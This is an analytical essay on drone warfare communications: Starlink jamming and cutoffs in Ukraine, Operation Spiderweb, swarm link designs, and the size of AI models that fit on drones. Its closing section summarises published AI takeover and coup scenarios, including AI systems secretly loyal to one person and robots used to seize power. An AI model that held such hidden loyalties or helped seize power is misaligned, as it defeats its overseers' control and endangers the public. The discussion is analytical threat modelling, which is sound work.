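Iran also jammed GPS, as it had since its war with Israel in June 2025. Ynetnews' *Iran uses military jamming to block Starlink* reports that Starlink worked in some places and had almost disappeared in others. Perhaps many terminals there still relied on GPS. The police also flew drones over houses to look for Starlink antennas, and they reportedly arrested fourteen people in one raid outside Tehran.

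### Russia's "Starlink killer"

In late August 2026 the Russian state news agency TASS reported that Russia had begun mass production of a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant ("Wave Dome Guarantor"). A pro-Kremlin newspaper called it a Starlink killer, and a defence industry source told TASS that several could close off an entire region and dozens could temporarily stop Starlink from working.

The system jams the satellite's receiver. According to the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, terminals transmit on eight channels, and the Russians point one dish at the satellite for each channel. He estimates that this affects about 20 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 2.5 km. The figure is plausible because the satellite would have difficulty separating a jammer's signal from that of a user 2.5 km away.

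Outside analysts agree that TASS exaggerated. Withington points out in The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026) that each system costs about $1.5 million and that drones can fly around the area it covers. Covering all of occupied Ukraine, roughly 115,000 square kilometres, would take almost 6,000 systems and more than $8 billion, even if their coverage areas did not overlap. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 28, 2026* (2026) adds that the system is largely stationary, while Ukraine's Starlink drones mostly hunt vehicles. The institute thinks TASS wanted to persuade the United States that letting Ukraine use Starlink over Russia was pointless.

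The cost argument is weaker for a road. Russia has placed many of these jammers along its highway to Crimea. Ukrainian drones using Starlink have destroyed so many fuel trucks on that road that Crimea has run short of fuel. To block Starlink for at least 2 km on either side of a 320 km road, Russia would need a jammer about every 3 km. About 105 jammers would cost around $160 million, which a large army could afford if the road mattered enough.

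Inside GNSS suggests that a drone could lock on to its target from outside the circle and finish the attack alone. This would often be difficult against a truck near the centre. If the software locks on at 1 km, a drone flying at 180 km/h has to cover 1.5 km with neither a pilot nor a lock. That takes 30 seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h moves 500 metres. The jammer is an easier target because it stays still and transmits a strong signal. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly hit such jammers, sometimes with drones that used other links.

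Ukrainian soldiers do report that such systems make Starlink less effective, and two of the analysts The Insider consulted accept that the systems have worked on some parts of the front. They can protect a fixed site, at least from drones that depend on Starlink, but that protection is not guaranteed. According to Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch Aug. 13-17, 2026* (2026), several were probably guarding the port of Novorossiysk, where a Ukrainian attack on 12 August stopped all three grain terminals.

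### How armies came to depend on one network

Ukrainian forces use Starlink to direct drones, gather intelligence and connect headquarters with units that have no other secure link. The OCHI system collects video from thousands of drone crews along the front, so a distant commander can watch many feeds at once. Ground robots often carry Starlink terminals too, because they sit so low that hills and trees soon block an ordinary radio signal, and they move slowly enough to keep an antenna pointed at the sky.

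Russia used Starlink without permission, through terminals bought abroad and registered to front men. At first its soldiers mainly used them on the ground, for internet access and drone video. In late 2025 they began fitting terminals to drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone, usually flies about 30 km, but with Starlink it attacked vehicles on a highway up to 100 km behind the front. Russian bloggers said another model, the BM-35, spent more than four hours over Kyiv. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) credits these drones with most of the increase in Russian strikes on supply routes in January 2026.

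Russia was already fitting some drones with target recognition by then. It still chose live piloting when it had a link that Ukraine could hardly jam, presumably because a pilot is better at finding a moving truck and deciding whether to hit it. So onboard autonomy is partly a substitute for a good link, and an army that regains a good link may use less autonomy.

### Faults and restrictions

SpaceX can cut off the entire front at once, on purpose or by accident. On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for two and a half hours. A SpaceX executive blamed the software that runs the core of the network (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*).

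Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink's global outage affected the whole front. His crews flew missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). His account suggests that the claim by Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, that without the internet the ability to fight is "practically gone" is too strong. FPV pilots near the front fly over direct radio or cable and can manage for a few hours without Starlink, but a headquarters that watches the battle through Starlink cannot see much during an outage.

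SpaceX may also have withheld Starlink service deliberately. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown over Kherson during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive, Reuters reports* cites three unnamed people who said that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, ordered an engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav in autumn 2022, when Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian force there. Drones lost their connection, artillery lost help with aiming, and a Ukrainian military source blamed the outage for the failure to surround the Russians. SpaceX disputes the report, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. Musk has said that he refused a Ukrainian request that year to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

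The restrictions of February 2026 are much better documented. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX first blocked terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, which stopped fast drones from using them. By 5 February it had disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list of registered users. The Ukrainian government decided who was on the list and SpaceX enforced it. That day at least nine Russian military bloggers reported lost connections, according to AFP's *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026).

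In the first weeks of the Starlink cutoff, one Ukrainian drone operator estimated that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack, according to The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026). A spokesperson for a Ukrainian brigade near Zaporizhzhia also saw fewer assaults and fewer FPV drones, and the Russian drone unit Rubikon stopped giving the locations of its strikes. The head of Estonian military intelligence said that Russian coordination had slowed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *How Starlink and Telegram outages hit Russian army* (2026). But he also blamed Russia's own restrictions on Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and video. Those restrictions began on 10 February, so the two effects are hard to separate.

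Russian forces soon found partial substitutes. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) reports that by 9 February they were receiving large numbers of terminals for Russian satellites. They also relied more on mesh networks, in which each drone passes signals to the next. A Ukrainian commander expected them to need about six months to find a real replacement for Starlink, but that estimate was too short for satellites. In July Russia launched 16 satellites for its own low-orbit network, but by the end of August none had reached the planned altitude, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026* (2026).

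Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, predicted that Russian command would become less efficient but would not collapse, because headquarters still had military radio and buried fibre-optic lines. That seems right, because the cut-off did the most harm to drones that needed live video deep behind the front, and headquarters could still send orders by slower means.

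SpaceX cut connections along the entire front in a few days, while Russia's $1.5 million jammer covers only 20 square kilometres. An AI system that commanded drones through a network it did not control could lose contact with them just as quickly, but if it controlled the network, it could cut off its opponents.

A hostile outsider can sometimes do the same without jamming anything. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers broke into the management system of another satellite network, Viasat's KA-SAT, and sent commands that wiped the memory of tens of thousands of modems across Europe.

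### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with 117 small quadcopters. Its agents had hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorries carried close to the bases. The drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones took off. The farthest base they hit, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The SBU said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about half of those.

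The drones sent video and received commands over Russia's mobile phone networks. President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. Mobile networks add some delay, but that mattered little because the targets were parked and the autopilot kept the drone steady between commands. The pilots could place their drones over weak points, such as the fuel tanks in a bomber's wings.

The SBU said that when some of the drones lost the signal, they switched to AI software as a fallback and continued along a planned route, and that the warhead exploded when the drone reached its target. It has not said how many drones did this. If most did, the operation is better evidence for onboard autonomy than for central links. But the published video shows that at least some drones kept a usable connection almost until impact.

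Operation Spiderweb's pilots flew the drones remotely and needed no long-range radio of their own, but people had to bring the drones within a few kilometres of their targets. That took months of smuggling and depended on lorries being in the right places. One lorry caught fire before it could launch its drones at another base.

Russia was not effectively jamming the mobile networks near the bases that day, and it had good reason not to jam them every day, because a jammer that blocks a drone's mobile modem also blocks the phones of everyone nearby, including the guards. Russia has since started switching off mobile internet when it expects drones. The monitoring group Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 regional shutdowns in July 2025, each of which also interrupted services such as card payments and taxi apps. According to Russian sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War, Russian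 forces have also used Ukraine's mobile networks, flying some drones into the country with Ukrainian SIM cards.

### Wars without a dense front line

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, mostly with aircraft, missiles and drones. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it brought down dozens of India's Israeli-made Harops, some with weapons and some by technical means, which presumably included jamming. Neither government has published enough evidence to show how many drones jamming stopped. The Harop would also be a poor test of jamming because it needs no guidance link.

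The links between aircraft, radars and headquarters are more informative, because the Indian and Pakistani headquarters both went on directing complicated operations while each side claimed successful electronic attacks on the other. Pakistani officials told Reuters that their air force combined data from the air, the ground and space into one picture for its commanders and pilots. Its fighters shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales at very long range. The officials also said they had attacked the Indian aircraft's electronics, which Indian officials disputed. India said it had jammed Pakistan's air defences on the first night. Three days later, Indian missiles damaged several Pakistani air bases.

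In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran with aircraft and with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. The drones struck air defences and missile launchers in the first hours. Israel has not disclosed how its agents controlled the drones, so this is weaker evidence than Operation Spiderweb. For the rest of the twelve-day war, Israel flew larger, remotely piloted drones over Iran to find launchers. Iran brought some down but could not stop the flights.

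Iran launched about 1,000 drones at Israel, most of them following stored routes by satellite navigation. Israel jams and spoofs satellite signals, but it also had hours of warning and shot down most of the drones with aircraft and missiles. Almost none hit anything. Control of the air mattered more than whether drones navigated onboard, as most of Iran's did, or were piloted remotely, as Israel's were.

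The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. New Space Economy's *The Role of Satellite Services in the 2026 US Iran War* (2026) describes satellites as central to the opening strikes, supporting communications, navigation and battle management. New Space Economy also reports that American forces used electronic warfare against Iranian satellites.

The Reaper, which General Hostage had called useless against modern defences in 2013, did well in this war. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, reports that the US Air Force's chief of staff called it the campaign's "MVP" (most valuable player). Several high-altitude drones watched the battlefield continuously and stayed in constant contact with other aircraft. Their success shows that central control can work against a country with many jammers, but it doesn't show that the links would survive a determined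 attempt to jam them, because it is unclear how hard Iran tried.

### Fronts and rear areas

Jamming has been most effective near the front in Ukraine, where both armies have had years to place their equipment. A front also takes far fewer jammers to cover than a whole country. In the earlier free-space example, a 50-watt jammer could break a 10 km link from up to 22 km away. In theory, 27 such jammers would cover a 1,200 km front. Even without overlap, covering all of Ukraine would take about 400, and all of Russia more than 11,000. Hills and the horizon would raise all three totals.

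The defender also needs its own signals more in the rear than at the front. Soldiers in a trench can switch off their phones while they jam, but hospitals, railways and police cannot go months without communicating. The army depends on some of the same mobile networks, which is one reason coups in capital cities raise different problems from attacks across a front. Commanders in the rear can also send orders through buried cables.

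Kyiv is an exception because it is heavily jammed despite being far from the front. Ukraine has built two jamming zones there over years of nightly attacks, and it mostly needs to block satellite navigation and particular control links, not every phone in the city. Preparation therefore matters more than distance. The Russian air bases were better targets for remotely piloted drones because their defenders did not expect small quadcopters to appear a few kilometres away.

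A government that controls its country's networks can shut them down instead of jamming them. Iran did this twice in 2026, from 8 to 25 January and for 86 days from 1 March. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that Iranian networks kept announcing 80–88% of their addresses to the rest of the internet while equipment inside Iran discarded the traffic, so from outside, much of the country still looked connected.

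In January the government also blocked text messages, allowed phone calls for only a few hours a day and disconnected many of the special SIM cards that gave trusted officials unrestricted access. Doctors went back to paper prescriptions. These measures would have stopped most drones that relied on Iranian mobile internet, but few governments would accept that much disruption before an attack had begun. They also left gaps, because some networks that seemed to have survived the shutdowns were connected through foreign providers, and their traffic never passed through the equipment that discarded other networks' traffic.

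## 2023 to 2026: what swarms and military networks still leave to a centre

No army can be sure that its links to headquarters will hold, so it has to settle in advance which decisions its machines may make if the links fail. In the systems Ukraine now uses, software on the drones controls how they fly and avoid collisions, and sometimes chooses which one attacks. People further back usually decide where to fight, what counts as a target and whether to attack.

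### Swarms and salvos

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as a group of autonomous machines that carry out a common mission with limited human control. News reports often use the word more loosely, for any large drone attack. The members of a swarm share what they detect, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. A hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes are only a large salvo. Drones that follow synchronized plans without exchanging messages may also look like a swarm from the ground, because planners coordinated their movements before take-off.

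Russia's Shahed raids are salvos by this definition. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that Shaheds reassign targets among themselves, though some of the decoys that fly with them may relay signals. Ukraine has software that coordinates drones in flight, but only in small groups, and neither side has true swarms at scale.

A salvo is more centralized than a swarm in one respect, because its planners make nearly every decision before launch and jamming doesn't transfer any of those decisions to the drones.

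### Three ways to connect twelve drones

Suppose twelve drones have to attack twelve trucks scattered over a few kilometres, and their operator is 10 km away.

With a central controller, one computer at the ground station collects every drone's position and assigns each drone a truck. It can find the best allocation because it has all the information. If the link to one drone fails, the other eleven carry on. If the station fails, or a jammer blocks its commands to all the drones, each drone falls back on its own lost-link behaviour and they stop coordinating.

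In a hierarchy, three extra drones act as relays, and each passes messages to four attackers. Losing a relay cuts off four attackers and leaves eight connected. Another drone may be able to take over if it has a suitable radio and the software allows it.

In a distributed swarm, each drone runs the same allocation software and exchanges messages with its neighbours. A single broken link rarely matters because messages can take another path. Jamming that splits the swarm in half is more serious. Each half then has six drones to assign and the same list of twelve trucks, so both may choose the six most valuable trucks, attacking those twice and the others not at all. A rule agreed in advance, such as taking the nearest trucks, avoids most of the duplication, but each half must still act without information about what the other is doing, as in the earlier example of the two mountain passes.

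| Design | One link fails | The operator's station falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | One drone drops out | All twelve fall back on lost-link behaviour |
| Hierarchy with relays | One drone drops out, or four if the link was a relay's | Groups carry on only if the relays can assign targets |
| Distributed swarm | Messages usually take another path | The swarm continues under its last order |
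| Stored plan, no messages | There is no link to fail | The drones continue with the plan |

Drones in a tight swarm can keep communicating with each other under jamming that cuts them off from their operator, because they are much closer to each other than to the operator. In the earlier free-space example, the signal from a 50-watt jammer 2 km from a drone is 1,250 times as strong on arrival as a 1-watt command sent from 10 km away. If a neighbouring drone sends the same 1-watt signal from 200 metres away, the jamming is only half as strong as the signal. A receiver that can tolerate jamming ten times as strong as the signal would lose the neighbour's signal only when the jammer came within about 450 metres.

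This advantage shrinks quickly as the drones spread out to search. If they are 5 km apart, the same jammer can break their links from 11 km away. Zak Kallenborn, a drone warfare expert at King's College London, expects all swarms to have difficulty keeping stable links between drones, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*.

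### The price of silence

Drones that exchange no messages can't lose contact with one another, but they coordinate worse. If each of the twelve drones picks a truck at random and every attack succeeds, the expected number of trucks hit is

$$12\left[1-\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{12}\right] \approx 7.8$$

About four trucks escape because some drones choose the same targets. Hitting 95% of the trucks on average would take 35 drones, nearly three times as many as a perfectly coordinated swarm would need.

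A stored plan removes the duplication by giving each drone its own truck before launch, but it works less well after losses. If the enemy shoots down four of the twelve drones at random, there is only about a 25% chance that the three most important trucks all still have a drone coming. A swarm that communicates can send its eight survivors to the eight most important trucks.

So an army can make up for poor coordination by sending more drones, at least when they are cheap. Russia uses its Shaheds in roughly this way.

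### What simulations show

*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on swarms whose members differ in hardware or role. It concludes that swarms without communication are "inherently immune to jamming at the cost of reduced coordination efficiency". It rates centralized, flat networks as the most vulnerable to jamming. It considers a hierarchy with dedicated relays sturdier than a flat network of equals, though losing a relay can split the group.

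The ranking is plausible, but the quantitative evidence for it is limited. In their review, Joshi and colleagues cite one study in which swarms trained under simulated jamming succeeded 40% more often than swarms using traditional methods. In another, drones that never communicated found 77% of the victims in simulated disaster zones, and flights with real quadcopters confirmed that the method could locate victims. Joshi and colleagues also warn that researchers measure success in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

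Some researchers have tried to get most of the benefit of a centre from a few messages. In Goarin and Loianno's method, which the review covers, each robot runs a neural network trained to imitate the best central allocation. The method outperformed auction-based methods when the robots could exchange only a few rounds of messages, and it worked for larger teams than those it was trained on. This would suit a jammed swarm, which might get a few short messages through but not a continuous stream.

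A swarm can also move to protect its links. The four simulated drones in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* have 0.1-watt radios and face a jammer listed at 100 dBm, which is 10 million watts and far more powerful than the jammers described so far. Once each drone pointed its antenna's blind spot at the jammer, software only had to choose where the drones should fly. This worked at least as well as choosing positions and antenna angles together, and took less computing. But the best place for a drone's radio may be a poor place to search for trucks.

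Messages between drones can also spread errors. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* simulated attacks that shifted one drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 metres, which could make a neighbour hit an obstacle while trying to keep formation.

### A swarm that flies without messages

Real machines have coordinated over poor communication links, though usually without an enemy. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots explored tunnels and caves where rock blocks radio. The winning team, CERBERUS, combined walking and flying robots. When it lost flying scouts, walking robots with other sensors partly made up for the loss. Unlike rock, however, a jammer's crew adapts to what the robots do.

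Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, tested a method meant for war by having three tiny quadcopters protect a small ground robot from a fourth quadcopter acting as the attacker. The defenders had no satellite navigation and exchanged no messages with one another or with the robot.

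Each defender circled the robot and measured its own position relative to the robot and the two neighbouring drones ten times a second. It slowed down if it was too close to the drone ahead and sped up if the drone behind was catching up. Under this rule, three drones should settle 120 degrees apart. No drone has to lead, and if one disappears, the others spread out to fill the gap.

When the attacker came within 3.5 metres of a defender, the defenders left the robot and surrounded the attacker. Once the attacker was within a metre of the robot, they closed in to ram the attacker. In the attack that the paper describes, they began circling the attacker after 4.1 seconds and closed in at 43.6 seconds. Their estimates of the attacker's position were off by only about 3 cm, but their spacing around the robot varied between 60 and 180 degrees, partly because each drone had to estimate the robot's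 speed itself and the estimates differed.

The test shows that the coordination rule works on real aircraft, but it leaves out the hardest parts of using it in combat. The quadcopters were too small to carry sensors, so a motion-capture system in the room supplied the relative positions, with some random error added. In effect, the drones could see in every direction without obstruction. Quadcopters this small could hardly run the software, so it presumably ran on a nearby computer that sent them waypoints by radio. If so, jamming that link would have stopped the defence, even though the defenders sent each other no messages.

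The speeds were also low. A person drove the robot at no more than 0.36 metres per second, and the defenders circled the attacker for almost 40 seconds. In that time, an FPV drone flying at 25 metres per second would cover about a kilometre. Silveria and colleagues give no success rate over repeated attacks and leave defence against several attackers at once to future work.

### What Ukrainian swarms leave to the operator

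The best-known swarm software in combat comes from Swarmer, a company that has worked with Ukrainian units since 2023. Kyiv Post lists three layers: Trident OS, which runs on each drone and protects its data and video; MINAS, which coordinates the drones as a group; and STYX, the command system people use to manage units.

A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that he usually flew three drones. Other units had used up to eight, and Swarmer had tested 25, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. In a typical attack on a trench, a reconnaissance drone maps the route for two bomber drones. The operator chooses the zone and orders the attack, and the drones decide which of them will drop the bombs and when.

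*Drone Swarms Go to War* describes the division in more detail. The drones choose which bomber goes next based on each one's distance to the target, remaining battery and supply of bombs. They keep attacking until they recognize that the target is destroyed. The operator can call off the mission but can message the drones only once a minute, which gives an enemy less to detect and jam. The software is designed to handle up to 690 drones, but nobody has shown this in combat.

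One short order a minute is easy to protect from jamming, because it can get through where video can't. But the operator also marks targets in video from the reconnaissance drone. If jamming cuts the video, the operator can still order an attack but no longer has a picture to base the order on. The drones could attack without that picture only if the operator had authorized the attack beforehand.

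Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, insist that a person confirms the target and makes the final decision. They develop these systems, so they have an interest in reassuring readers, but they also point out a serious limit. Once links begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and autonomy can make the consequences arrive faster. For example, a drone's ability to reach a depot on its own is no help if the enemy left the day before.

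They also write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions. According to Swarmer's description, relayed by Renaissance Capital, drones carrying Trident OS flew these missions "at varying degrees of autonomy", so many of them may have involved one drone and one pilot. The figure is therefore weak evidence about swarms, though it is good evidence that the onboard software is widely used.

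Ukraine has also applied group control to cargo drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on the map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them and takes manual control of each only in the last minutes.

If a trip lasts 30 minutes and the operator flies only the last three minutes, one person could in principle handle ten drones in turn. The battalion that adopted the system doubled its deliveries within a month, although the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine doesn't say whether the battalion also received more drones. The operator still needs a working link to each drone at the end of its trip, when it is probably closest to the enemy's jammers, so the ministry overstates when it calls the drones invulnerable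 to electronic warfare.

### Delta and Lattice

The information behind an attack is often more centralized than the attack itself. Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map of the war. Drone crews, sensors and informants supply the data, software helps identify vehicles in drone video, and users with permission can see enemy positions on a phone or laptop. A crew that loses its connection to Delta can still fly its drone, but its map stops updating. If a supply truck is moving at 40 km/h, its position on that map could be wrong by 20 km after half an hour.

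Delta also lets commanders compare units and monitor attacks. Ukraine has built a reward scheme on this kind of data, in which drone crews submit video of their hits, earn points and exchange them for new equipment. In 2025 the government doubled the reward for killing a soldier from six points to twelve. This gave thousands of crews more reason to attack soldiers, without sending them orders or altering their drones. Jamming could not have prevented this, since a crew can learn of the new point values days before it next flies.

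Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, connects sensors and weapons more directly. It combines reports from radars, cameras and drones into one picture and lets an operator give tasks to machines from different manufacturers. Anduril designed it as a mesh in which machines keep copies of the data they need and pass updates to one another when they can. Its surveillance towers on the US border recognize people and vehicles themselves, add them to the shared picture and alert agents, who decide what to do next without having to watch every camera.

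The centre also has to decide who may see the battlefield picture and who may give tasks to which machines. These permissions are a form of central control that people rarely notice when it works. In September 2025 an internal US Army memo rated an early version of a new command network, built by Anduril and partners, as "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what or check what users were doing. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems. Delta has had a more ordinary security problem. In December 2022, hackers sent its users fake notices about security certificates, which installed software that stole files and passwords.

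A mesh network makes it harder for a jammer to cut off data, but it doesn't decentralize permissions. If one office issues every user's credentials, it can lock out a brigade even when all the brigade's radios work. The office may be unable to lock out a unit that is already cut off, because the unit may keep using the permissions stored on its machines until they expire. A short expiry therefore gives the centre more control but makes the unit less able to fight alone.

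### From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has been trying to buy large numbers of autonomous machines since August 2023, when the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands within two years. Replicator had delivered hundreds by the deadline, but it also paid for software to let drones from different makers work together and for networks that could keep them connected under attack.

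The effort then moved to a new group in the Pentagon, and a separate programme of about $1 billion set out to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many machines. An AI system in that role would issue mission orders from the centre without needing to fly anything itself.

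The US military's organization for drones and robots also became more centralized in 2026. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have similar powers to a military service. But Hegseth also promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command.

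The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. An internal memo of 30 November 2026, described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead it and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Creating this kind of command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

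The mission quoted in the memo is mostly to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned forces, and the early tasks concern purchasing powers and careers in robotics. Nothing published so far requires the command to pilot drones live or choose targets. It would centralize influence over which drones US forces buy, how they train people to use them and probably which software the drones share. Influence over shared software matters for central control, and enemy jamming at the front doesn't affect it.

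### The comparison with mission command

Armies worked out how to fight with bad communications long before drones. Under mission command, a doctrine with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Subordinates may depart from an order if the situation has changed and another action would better serve the order's purpose. The US Army's current doctrine calls this "disciplined initiative".

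The Ukrainian swarms follow part of this model. The operator sets the zone and the task, and the drones work out the details, but without understanding the task's purpose. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to destroy a bridge so that enemy tanks can't cross a river, but arrives to find the tanks fording it a kilometre upstream. A competent officer would attack the tanks or block the ford, while a drone with the bridge's coordinates would attack the bridge. A swarm told to hunt tanks in a zone around the bridge might do better if the zone happened to include the ford.

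Planners can anticipate some of these cases and write rules for them, such as "if tanks are crossing elsewhere, attack those first". But they can't anticipate every case, and they have to write the rules before the link fails. Current machines therefore leave more planning to the centre than human subordinates do, even though they need less contact with it during the attack. An officer can also question or refuse an order, which none of these machines can meaningfully do.

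Good communication links weaken mission command among people as well. A general who can watch a platoon's drone video live will be tempted to direct the platoon. Ukraine's shared networks make this possible along the whole front, so how much is decided locally and how much centrally can change from hour to hour as connections improve or worsen.

### How large a model fits on a drone

A drone with a more capable AI model on board might be able to infer the purpose of the bridge order. Current terminal guidance uses far simpler software. A neural network that recognizes vehicles may have about 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up 10 megabytes, which almost any small computer can hold.

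General-purpose language models are much larger. Engineers can compress them to about 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter with a modest loss of quality. The memory needed for the parameters alone is then

$$10^{12} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 500\ \text{GB}, \qquad 8 \times 10^{9} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 4\ \text{GB}$$

for a model with a trillion parameters, roughly the scale of the large models that run in data centres, and for a small one with 8 billion.

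The table compares these sizes with Nvidia's Jetson computers, a family that includes the processors reported in some Russian drones. Prices are for the developer kits at launch. The last two columns show how many computers it would take just to store the trillion-parameter model, what they would cost, and how much electricity they would use at full power.

| Computer | Memory | Full power | Price | Number needed for 500 GB | Their total cost and power |
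|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 25 W | $249 | 63 | $15,700 and 1,575 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 60 W | $1,999 | 8 | $16,000 and 480 W |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 130 W | $3,499 | 4 | $14,000 and 520 W |

The small model fits on the cheapest of these, with 4 GB left for the camera software and everything else. A drone that uses 500 watts to fly for 20 minutes would lose about a minute of flight to the computer's 25 watts. The large model would need at least $14,000 of computers on a drone that may cost $500 and explode when it reaches its target. Four Thors would cut the same flight to under 10 minutes, before counting their weight. After loading the model, they would have almost no memory left to run it.

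Speed is also a limit. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, an ordinary model must read all its parameters from memory. The Orin Nano can read about 102 GB per second, so a 4 GB model can produce at most about 25 tokens per second. Two short sentences of reasoning, about 50 tokens, take two seconds, and in that time an FPV drone moving at 25 metres per second flies 50 metres. A designer would therefore leave the steering to the small recognition network and use the language model for slower decisions, such as whether to go on to the ford.

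The large model doesn't have to be on the attack drone, though. A truck, a ship or a large aircraft can easily supply 520 watts. If a $14,000 computer in a truck serves twelve drones, it costs about $1,200 per drone and isn't destroyed when they attack. It could be a few kilometres behind them, connected by cable or short-range radio, and keep working when jamming cuts its link to the rear. This is the hierarchy with relays again, with a capable AI model at the middle level, and it would give the enemy good reason to look for the truck.

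### What a cut-off machine can decide

The more advanced drones can still navigate by camera after losing all contact, and can attack a vehicle they select within an area set by people. If the drones in a swarm can still communicate with one another, they can also divide up targets and replace losses. But these machines can't reliably judge whether a target is worth attacking, whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees, or whether the order still makes sense. People either decide these questions in advance, by choosing the area and the permitted targets, or leave them undecided.

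Smaller and better models would change this gradually. Shrinking a model from a trillion parameters to 8 billion is a 125-fold reduction, or about seven halvings. If the size needed for a given task halves every year, an ability that now takes a trillion parameters would fit on the $249 computer in about seven years. If it halves every six months, that would take about three and a half years. Both rates are assumptions, and the size needed will fall more slowly for some abilities than for others. A small model can't store as many facts as a large one, though a drone that only has to understand one river crossing may not need many.

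With such a model, a commander could send fewer and less detailed orders, and a jammer would gain less by cutting the link. The machine would still need outside information, because its cameras cover only what is in front of it. Even the best onboard model could not detect from them that another unit had already blocked the ford or that a ceasefire had begun an hour earlier.

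## 2025 to 2026: AI takeover scenarios and the links they need

Unlike the drones in Ukraine, the machines in the best-known takeover scenarios could replace soldiers altogether. Two scenarios from April 2025 are detailed enough to examine step by step. In one, a person uses AI to stage a coup, and in the other an AI system takes power for itself. Neither covers how jamming would affect the plan, so this section infers that from the communication links each step would need.

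### Four military routes to a coup

A coup today needs soldiers, who can refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes four ways one person might gain enough military force to seize a country if fully autonomous machines replaced soldiers.

One is a flawed command structure. In their example, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state can reasonably ask for obedience, since in many countries the head of state is formally the commander-in-chief, and a war scare leaves little time to debate the request.

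Secret loyalties are hidden dispositions to serve someone other than the stated users. In Forethought's story, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project in 2030. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build the same loyalty into every later generation. The army ends up with drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals can't countermand the order.

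A takeover by hacking can work even if the machines were loyal beforehand. In this scenario, someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else breaks into many military systems at once, disables some and uses the others. In Forethought's version, a president does this to his own army after the legislature opposes him.

The last route is a rapid, secret build-up, which would work even if the national army had never automated. In this scenario, a company's AI systems run its factories and a large robot workforce. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make tiny drones that "neutralise" key officials, and thousands more drones patrol the capital.

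### What each route has to send

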